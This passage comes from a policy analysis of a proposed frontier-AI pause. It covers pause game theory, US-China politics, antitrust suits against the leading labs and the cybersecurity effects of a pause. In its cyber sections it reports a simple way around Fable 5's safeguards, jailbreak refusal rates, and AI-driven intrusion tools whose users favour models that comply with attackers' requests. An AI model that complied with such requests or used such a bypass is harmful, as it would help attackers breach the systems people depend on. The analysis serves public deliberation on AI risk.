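If we ignore the follower, the last two policies reduce the leader's risk from 75% to 65% and 68%. But both slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are already very powerful. The follower then catches up at a high level of capability, and there are two dangerous programmes instead of one. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

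Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used in AI research resembles the policy of using older models. His wait would follow big jumps in capability, so it might not have the same effect, but the result is a good reason to ask when a pacing rule would slow development. A pause at the start does much better in this model of the race, because the leader accumulates safety knowledge while the follower's AI is still fairly weak.

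The difference between the two columns shows that the assumption about how the danger ends matters more than the choice of policy. If a careless follower can still cause a catastrophe after the leader has finished safely, a pause by one country achieves little in this scenario. The risk then depends heavily on the follower's own safety research. If the follower did as much of it as the leader does at full speed, the risk with a 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 62%.

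### How long a joint pause could last

An agreement would stop both countries, so the capability gap between them would stay the same. Gan finds that the agreement would still become harder to keep, because both countries would go on acquiring chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months during a planned three-year pause. A follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. It would need 8.6 months if it waited a year before cheating, and 5.7 months if it waited two. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond as the pause went on.

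Inspectors can make up for this by looking harder, at a price. Each country compares what it would gain by cheating with the chance of getting caught in time. With Gan's values, a 32% chance is enough to keep it honest. To provide that chance, the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme has to be at least

0.383 / (catch-up time in months).

Neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056 a month, because beyond that, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to it. The required rate reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. After that, the agreement is no longer worthwhile for both sides.

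If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could afford twice as much of it and the agreement would hold until month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause would remain for a country that cheated to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never sign. Countries with equal compute could not start an agreement at the original cost, because 4.4 months is already too short, but they could at half the cost.

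Gan chose most of the inputs for illustration, including the cost of monitoring, the values that governments place on survival and on controlling advanced AI, and the chances of catastrophe (10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do). When Gan substitutes the much higher racing risk from the main scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even after catching the follower cheating, and the follower would know this.

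The example also assumes that a government loses something vital as soon as a rival passes the level at which it paused. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheated for the whole three years without any response would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final level first after restarting. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, such as for military use.

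The dates are not very useful as predictions. The direction is more reliable because it depends only on chips continuing to accumulate and a secret programme being able to use them. A treaty could slow that accumulation by limiting chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows. It could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which extends the agreement to month 25.5 in Gan's example.

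### Beijing's response and American leverage

China's government has not offered to slow down. In September its foreign ministry responded to Amodei by complaining of fearmongering and calling for open and inclusive development of AI. The experts Qi interviewed for Global Times were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies want others to slow down while they themselves carry on, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a cover for protecting investors. Scholars at Fudan University had similarly thought that the White House's statements on distillation were meant to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests.

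There is some evidence for these commentators' view. Amodei's essay asks for stricter chip controls and action against distillation as part of the same plan, and Anthropic has separately argued that such measures would secure the American lead. Washington sees these measures as a way to gain enough time for a slowdown, but they look to Beijing like an attempt to win. The measures that would most delay China in catching up are therefore also the most likely to make it refuse an agreement.

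Still, China's leaders don't act as if every month counts. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Astral Codex Ten argues that China accepts a lag in models for now and hopes to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. A training moratorium would not affect most of those uses. If so, China might not rush to take the lead during an American pause, but it would also have little reason to make concessions in exchange for one.

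Pausing first might weaken the American position in talks on a freeze, such as those Susan Rice wants. On this argument, restraint is the main thing Washington has to offer, and China would have no need to make concessions for something it had already received. It could negotiate slowly while its companies caught up.

The opposite case is that American companies would disprove Ma's prediction by actually stopping, and an offer to extend the pause would then be more believable than one made while they were still developing at full speed. If China does rely heavily on American models, Washington could also wait some months for an answer and then restart while still ahead. Nobody has tried this, so the evidence is limited to estimates of catch-up time. These favour a short pause with an announced end date over an open-ended one, since the threat to restart weakens as the gap closes.

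Qian found that people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before a pause could not say how big it had to be. She argues that anxiety about China draws on much more than model capabilities, so a longer lead may never feel long enough. Waiting for one could also make a deal harder to reach. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind needs more persuading to accept a joint pause when it is far behind. But in Gan's model, a follower with nearly as much compute as the leader is harder to police. A narrower gap could therefore make China more willing to agree to a pause, but also make the agreement harder to enforce.

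## Whether a pause would entrench the leading companies

Smaller AI developers, like China, are behind the leading American companies, and a pause could either keep them there or let them catch up. When the leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, several smaller ones suspected them of trying to protect their market. Whether a pause would protect it depends mainly on which training has to stop.

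### Two ways to write the rule

If a one-year pause stopped all training of new models, a developer six months behind the leaders at the start would still be six months behind at the end. During that year, the leaders would sell the best models with no risk of anyone overtaking them.

A total halt would protect the leaders' advantage, but a cap at the level they had already reached would let the company behind them catch up. Customers could then get an equally good model from at least one more company, so the leaders would have to compete on price and service.

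Catching up takes time, though. Gan estimated that a country six months behind would need 4.4 to 12 months, depending largely on its compute, and a small company would probably need longer than a well-equipped country. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that knew exactly how to copy a new model might need three months for the training run. Companies like MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs. A pause of a few weeks would leave the follower behind under either rule.

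Whether a pause would entrench the leaders also depends on how regulators define the cap. If they set it in FLOP, the leaders could keep improving their models with better algorithms, while a follower would still have to pay for a training run as large as theirs. A cap on capability would prevent those improvements, but testers would have to judge when a follower had matched the leaders.

### What smaller developers fear

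In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy predicts that after an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

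Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, feared that smaller rivals would be unable to compete on quality and have to sell themselves to a leader or close. The AI search company Perplexity recommended being sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most compute, capital and distribution.

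Bellamy and Bedoya describe a total halt. Frosst's objection is less clear, because a private slowdown among the leaders would not bind Cohere, which could use the time to catch up. He would have a stronger case if the slowdown became a rule for everyone, or if the leaders wrote safety standards that smaller companies could not afford. Security and monitoring were very expensive even for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. A company that matched the leaders' capabilities under a cap might still be unable to release its model because it could not pay for similar safeguards.

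The leading companies respond that the same rules should apply to all. When Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a company spokesperson said policies should cover "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Industry-wide rules would stop rivals from taking advantage of OpenAI's restraint, but the smaller developers fear such rules. Anthropic's legislative framework addresses this fear better because it exempts companies that earn and spend relatively little on AI, though a well-funded company behind the leaders would still have to comply.

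Many businesses choose cheaper models over the best one, though the critics also assume that customers stay with the best. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that use of open-weight models surged in the spring because companies found the flagship models too expensive. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, called frontier AI excessive for everyday work and said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less. By July, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese open-weight ones, according to aiproem in *Virtual Fireside*.

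OpenRouter's customers have made an effort to compare models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Heavy use also doesn't guarantee much income. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. During a total halt, trailing companies could still win customers who wanted cheap, adequate AI, but the leaders would keep those who pay most for quality.

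### Which rule the proposals resemble

| Proposal | What a developer six months behind could do | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Susan Rice's freeze with China | Sell its existing models, but not train or release new ones | Total halt |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Train only models far smaller than today's best | Total halt, but stricter |
| Ban on superintelligence (Casar and Sanders) | Catch up with the leaders, who could also keep advancing for now | Cap, set above today's level |
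| Amodei's plan for legislation | Catch up while a leader waits 60 to 90 days before using its newest model for AI research | Cap, but brief and partial |
| Private slowdown among the leaders | Catch up and overtake | Neither, because followers are exempt |

The draft treaty would be the worst of these proposals for developers trying to catch up, because nobody could train a competitor to today's frontier models, possibly for decades. Rice's freeze could also protect the leading companies for a long time, since it would last until both governments could ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control. Bellamy's institute might fall outside the freeze if the agreement covered only the United States and China.

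In November 2026 a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. An order against only these five companies would leave other developers free to overtake them. Critics could therefore object that the suit would hand the lead to less careful developers, but not that it would entrench the current leaders.

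### Why the leaders want to slow down together

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and removes only part of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how strong the pressure against slowing down might be. In its model, three equally matched companies choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. The sooner a company builds AI that outperforms top experts, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of the companies ruins all three.

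Each company accepts another month's delay only if it would reduce the total danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of companies, and r is the ordinary cost of waiting for profits, 0.25% a month. κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (one half). With three companies, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. (Danger here means the monthly risks added together.)

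A common rule slows all three companies equally, so none gains a head start. Whoever sets the rule also considers the danger to all three, whereas a company acting alone considers only its own share. The threshold falls to r, which is 33 times lower.

| What the companies do | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows almost to a stop and the others respond | Depends on the company | 57% |
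| All follow a common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow the common rule that suits them best jointly | 69 months | 6% |

When one company slows almost to a stop, its two rivals reduce the share of their compute used for capability research only from 50% to 35%. This reduces risk by about 27% as much as applying the same limit to all three companies would. A voluntary agreement wouldn't hold either, because each company would gain by speeding up again while the others kept to it.

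Gan set κ to the value that makes three companies race as fast as the scenario assumes, given a 75% risk, rather than measuring it. At a 25% risk, the threshold for racing companies is only 1.7% a month. With the main value of κ, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning by 2.5, and a six-month lead by about 1.6. A follower six months behind a single leader would still have a 39% chance of winning, so the leader would be far from the market dominance that Bellamy predicts.

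In Gan's model, the risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A cap that let several followers catch up would be good for customers, but it could leave more companies racing after the pause. Gan assumes that each added company has as much compute as the others. Smaller developers have less, so these figures probably overstate the danger from them.

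In theory, the leading companies could avoid both problems by publishing all their capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Smaller developers would benefit most. But foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of this calculation, would get the same findings.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already brought an antitrust suit over the companies' wish to slow down together. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, and want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

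*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*, in which the plaintiffs say a cartel formed in public. They point to Amodei's essay and to his rivals' endorsements the same day, including Musk's "Dario is right", posted within about an hour. They also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July, and that OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

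The plaintiffs argue that a subscriber pays for a company's best models and for the improvements it keeps adding, so if rivals agree to improve more slowly, the subscriber gets less for the same monthly fee. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge" and don't claim that anyone raised prices. They want three times their losses in damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation, or even an exemption from antitrust law. But they argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

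The law treats these cases differently because of who makes the decision. The plaintiffs rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between separate businesses. A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement with its competitors, who remain free to win its customers. If Congress orders a slowdown, companies are obeying the law, and elected officials have weighed the loss of competition against the gain in safety. When rivals agree among themselves to slow down, customers lose the benefit of competition and have no say, while the companies may profit.

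Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Agreements on safety standards have a better chance. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance calls for weighing the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standards work. This guidance might cover a shared method for testing models, but a shared limit on how fast to improve them is much closer to what the plaintiffs allege.

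Even so, the plaintiffs have a lot to prove. Executives who praise an essay may simply agree with it, and Altman's clearest commitment was to give outside evaluators access, which OpenAI can do without Anthropic. The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products had not yet appeared when they sued. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so a court would have to estimate how much better those models would have been without the alleged agreement.

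The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the suit and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. In early October, the court's calendar listed the first case conference for 23 December.

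### The waiver Amodei asked for

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem in his September essay, where he wrote that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

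The two positions are not hard to reconcile. Altman was talking about starting work that would give the public confidence in AI safety, and a company can admit outside evaluators on its own. A waiver would matter for Amodei's second step, common limits on the rate of progress, because companies would have to agree on something they would otherwise compete over.

The request has had a mixed reception in Congress. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley rejected the idea on 30 September, saying "No to them colluding any further" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). He wants companies to pay for the damage when they design AI agents recklessly. Liability would give each company a reason to be careful without any agreement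 between them, though a company might still judge that falling behind would cost it more than a lawsuit.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed another approach that avoids coordination between companies. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

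By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes the exemption they wanted as broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond a waiver for some safety conversations. In business, a "moat" is a barrier that keeps competitors out. The administration's criticism would fit a waiver that let the leading companies set conditions for everyone else, but a waiver that let them limit only their own progress would help competitors catch up.

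### Revenue and investment

Frontier developers earn revenue from their current models but raise money based on the models they expect to build. Several have committed to years of spending on data centres and would still owe that money during a pause. A total halt would leave them without a stronger model to justify higher prices. A cap would do the same, and they would also lose customers to competitors that had caught up.

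ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American companies financially, but doubts that Chinese companies would necessarily gain the lost revenue. One reason is that Chinese developers give away most of their best models. A business that switched from Claude to a free Chinese model would pay whoever hosted it, which could be an American cloud company.

The leaders could recover some of the loss by using idle research chips to serve customers. In Gan's example, moving all the capability research chips to this use would slightly more than double the compute that customers get. That could lower prices or reduce limits on use. It would bring in more revenue only if people wanted that much more of the same models. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't be used to test this.

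AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, which suggests that investors expect losses. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, so the fall reflects fears for other companies in the industry, such as chipmakers, and doesn't show whether investors thought the leading developers would gain. aiproem argues that the largest technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres for a few AI developers, and that slower growth at those developers would cause a very large earnings problem. The usual answer is that cheaper AI will attract enough new customers to fill the data centres.

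Smaller developers might run out of money before larger ones during a pause. Mint reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise funds, which is why an analyst at Morningstar calls stalling "an existential risk" for them. He was discussing American chip controls, but a total halt would also leave these companies with nothing new to show investors. Alibaba, Tencent, Google and Meta could pay for a long pause out of their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses, so a long halt could weaken them against Google even if it protected them from smaller rivals such as Cohere.

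## Whether defenders against cyberattacks would lose ground

A pause would affect which models attackers and defenders of computer systems can use. Both start by looking for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider do something the owner never intended. A model that is good at finding them helps either side.

Safeguards can't cleanly separate attack from defense, because defenders ask models to find and fix flaws in code every day, and attackers can make the same request. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

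An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it at once, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix (a patch), test it, and get every user to install it. If both sides get a new model on the same day, the attacker will usually be ready first. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned in April that attackers would gain disproportionately because today's patching routines were not designed for so many flaws, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Defenders may gain the advantage in the longer run, because developers can run the same model on their code before releasing it. It therefore matters a lot whether defenders get a model first, and how long their head start lasts.

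### What attackers would keep

The opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon compares a pause to unilateral disarmament. It criticizes a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban the construction of more AI computing power in the United States. The piece argues that attackers would ignore the rules and keep the models they have, while Americans would lose the next generation of tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

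Attackers would keep the models they already have. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI to automate break-ins. Its author published it in July, supposedly for authorised security tests, and criminals have used it since at least August. In some cases they gained privileged access to a network less than three hours after choosing the target. The author withdrew the tool in October, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

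ARTEX has no model of its own, so attackers connect it to one they choose, such as Claude or GPT. The FBI found that they mostly preferred DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and capable enough, and which apparently comply with attackers' requests. Other attackers steal access to models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a group, detected by Amazon, that stole the keys to other people's AI accounts and used those accounts to pay for searching for more keys.

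A halt to frontier training would barely affect these attackers. But their success also weakens the second half of the argument, because many of their victims could already have used better models than the attackers did. The FBI says ARTEX works especially well against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. A stronger model won't help an organisation that never checks those systems.

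Defenders can also do a lot with modest tools. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off OpenAI's agents in July with the help of open-weight models, though it took considerable effort. The argument that a pause would disarm defenders is stronger if open-weight developers keep improving their models during it, since attackers would then get better tools and defenders would not.

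### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the public, but shared it with partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, which about 50 joined at first. The launch page named 11 organisations that would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

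On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on any one of most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers will probably need such tools, so the programme reached only a tiny share.

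The public got a safer version, Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the partners got Mythos Preview. When a user asked Fable about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed the question to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5, released the same day to a restricted group, was the same model with fewer safeguards. The US government's order took both models away three days later, and the government lifted it at the end of the month, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The order did not affect Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners could presumably still use it.

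In August Anthropic also widened access by letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers received only a list of flaws and suggested patches, and could not ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than letting people use the model directly.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

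By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and fixed them. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A stronger model led directly to more repairs for an organisation with enough engineers.

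Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and by late May had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives later totals for flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
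| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. Most of the reports (3,225) went out without an outside check, so some will turn out to be false alarms. Anthropic has also confirmed other flaws that it hasn't yet reported because it lacks the staff.

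Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He finds only 217, just 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 217 are the entries Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include patches that maintainers released without replying to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fixed in their own products. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data.

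Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But developers usually publish a vulnerability only once a patch is ready, so one would also expect few attacks if this system were working.

His complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. In May, volunteers on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found only one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports, they rejected 19, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. KIberblick cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severely. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

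Installing patches is another bottleneck. In November a classified internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down while staff were patching a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the American aviation authority also had outages that week, but Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that officials had publicly connected only the NSA's to AI. The main US cybersecurity agency had lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump took office. The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth said she was hearing of a six-month backlog at firms that help victims of attacks, according to NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*.

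Most defenders in late 2026 are therefore limited by how quickly they can fix flaws, and they could spend a year fixing those that existing models can find. A halt to training would not slow the flow of reports much, because current models would keep finding flaws. But it would prevent a stronger model from finding subtler ones before maintainers had dealt with these.

Stronger models could still help with repair. Glasswing partners use Mythos to write patches, and a more accurate model would waste less of maintainers' time on false alarms and inflated severity ratings. A pause would delay that help, but public models weaker than Mythos already write usable patches. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code, which they could fix without waiting for a volunteer.

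Open-source projects need more hours of human work, which money would buy with or without a pause. Anthropic earlier made $4 million in direct donations and has since offered $35 million for open-source security in credits for using Claude. The credits will help to the extent that Claude can do the maintainers' work.

### Astra and a hardened network

OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches it if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened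 operating system and built working attacks on them.

After the slowdown, OpenAI planned a general release of Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. In tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group of testers would get fuller access at launch, and more defenders would get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some legitimate defensive work at first.

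Most defenders therefore got a smaller head start than Anthropic's partners had. They received the restricted model at the same time as everyone else and had to wait for the version that would help them most.

The UK AI Security Institute later tested how much difference Astra made, using a simulated corporate network it built with the security company SpecterOps. The network had strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take control of the research part of the network in every run, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

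The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Supporters of a pause can point out that this network withstood OpenAI's best model of early summer but not its September one. If every developer had stopped at the level of GPT-5.6, the same defences might have lasted. With development continuing, defenders have to improve even a well-built network every few months. Opponents can point out that the stronger models exploited a mistake involving the router that the professionals who built and reviewed the network had missed. A defender with access to Astra could have found that mistake first.

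### How long a head start lasts

A worldwide training halt would deny stronger models to both attackers and defenders, while a release delay can let defenders use a new model before the public does.

| Measure | Best model for defenders | What attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| Total halt worldwide | Today's best | Today's weaker models, unless someone steals a better one |
| Worldwide cap at today's level | Today's best | Eventually an open-weight model just as good |
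| Halt in the United States alone | Today's best, later perhaps a foreign one | Foreign models that catch up and may overtake |
| Release delay with first access | The newest | Improving models that stay some months behind |

The cap in the second row would let smaller developers compete with the leaders, but defenders would lose their advantage once one of those developers published its model's weights. A US-only halt would have the same problem, and foreign models might also pull ahead. Defenders would have at most 4.4 to 12 months before attackers had equally good models, based on Gan's catch-up estimates.

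How much of a head start a release delay gives defenders depends on which competing models they are worried about. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, but at least one was much quicker. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by mid-May, five weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, compared with six for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI can monitor its customers and block misuse, whereas nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer.

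The UK institute's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months comes from its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the four-month figure comes from short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks, where the evidence is weaker. The gap may be longer for the hardest work. In July, British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on 20 of them, while Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model, achieved it on none. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, though.

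The software industry usually allows 90 days to fix a reported flaw, so four to seven months covers one or two such periods. A company like Mozilla can do a great deal in that time, but volunteers can't. If they patched all 629 flaws in the seven months after Glasswing launched, they averaged about 90 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reports would take them more than four years. Some of those reports are false alarms and the pace may improve, but even a year's pause would leave much of the backlog unless somebody paid for more repairs.

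Delaying the release of a finished model would lengthen defenders' head start only to the extent that open-weight developers learn from released models. Giving defenders the model earlier would help either way, so a company should give them access as soon as it has a model it can safely share.

Frontier AI would also keep improving during a release delay. In February the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber task that AI could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At that rate, the task length would grow about sixfold in a year. Even if defenders stayed six months ahead of attackers, their precautions could stop working within a year.

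A short head start would probably achieve less against biological misuse than against cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted Fable 5's answers on both biology and cybersecurity, so it saw some danger in both. But a software company can send out a patch within hours of finishing it, while a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing. A few months of first access might improve detection or early vaccine research without protecting many people. This makes a longer pause more attractive, although the pause would also delay any model that could speed up vaccine work.

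### Stealing the weights

An attacker who stole a frontier model's weights could remove the safeguards and run the model privately, without waiting for open-weight developers to catch up, and the company could not recall it. RAND has judged that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible, and this applies whether or not companies are training new models.

A pause would make a stolen model valuable for longer. Open-weight models currently catch up with a frontier model about six months after its release, so stealing its weights gives only a temporary advantage. Under a worldwide halt, the same weights would remain the best available until the halt ended, and thieves would have until then to try to steal them.

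Nobody knows how likely a theft is, but suppose the chance is 2% a month. If development continues and a model stays ahead for six months, the chance that someone steals it in that time is about 11%. If a halt keeps it ahead for a year, the chance is about 22%. The yearly chance of some theft would be the same in both cases, because continued development would give thieves new models to target, but each theft would matter for less time than under a halt.

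Companies could use a halt to improve their security, as OpenAI did during its own. If new measures halved the monthly risk from the first day, the yearly risk would fall back to about 11%. If the measures took six months to put in place, the yearly risk would still be about 17%.

The UK institute's test suggests that companies should not wait. The simulated company did sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain control of its research systems, roughly as someone stealing weights would want to do. Astra-class models already exist, so a halt would not remove this threat. But it would give a company time to test its defences against the strongest attacker it knows of and fix what it found before a stronger model arrived. However, the inspections a treaty requires could expose weights as well as methods.

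## What happens when a pause ends

A pause can also do harm after it ends. One of Belrose's fears was that computing power would build up during a pause (a "compute overhang") and let developers make a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

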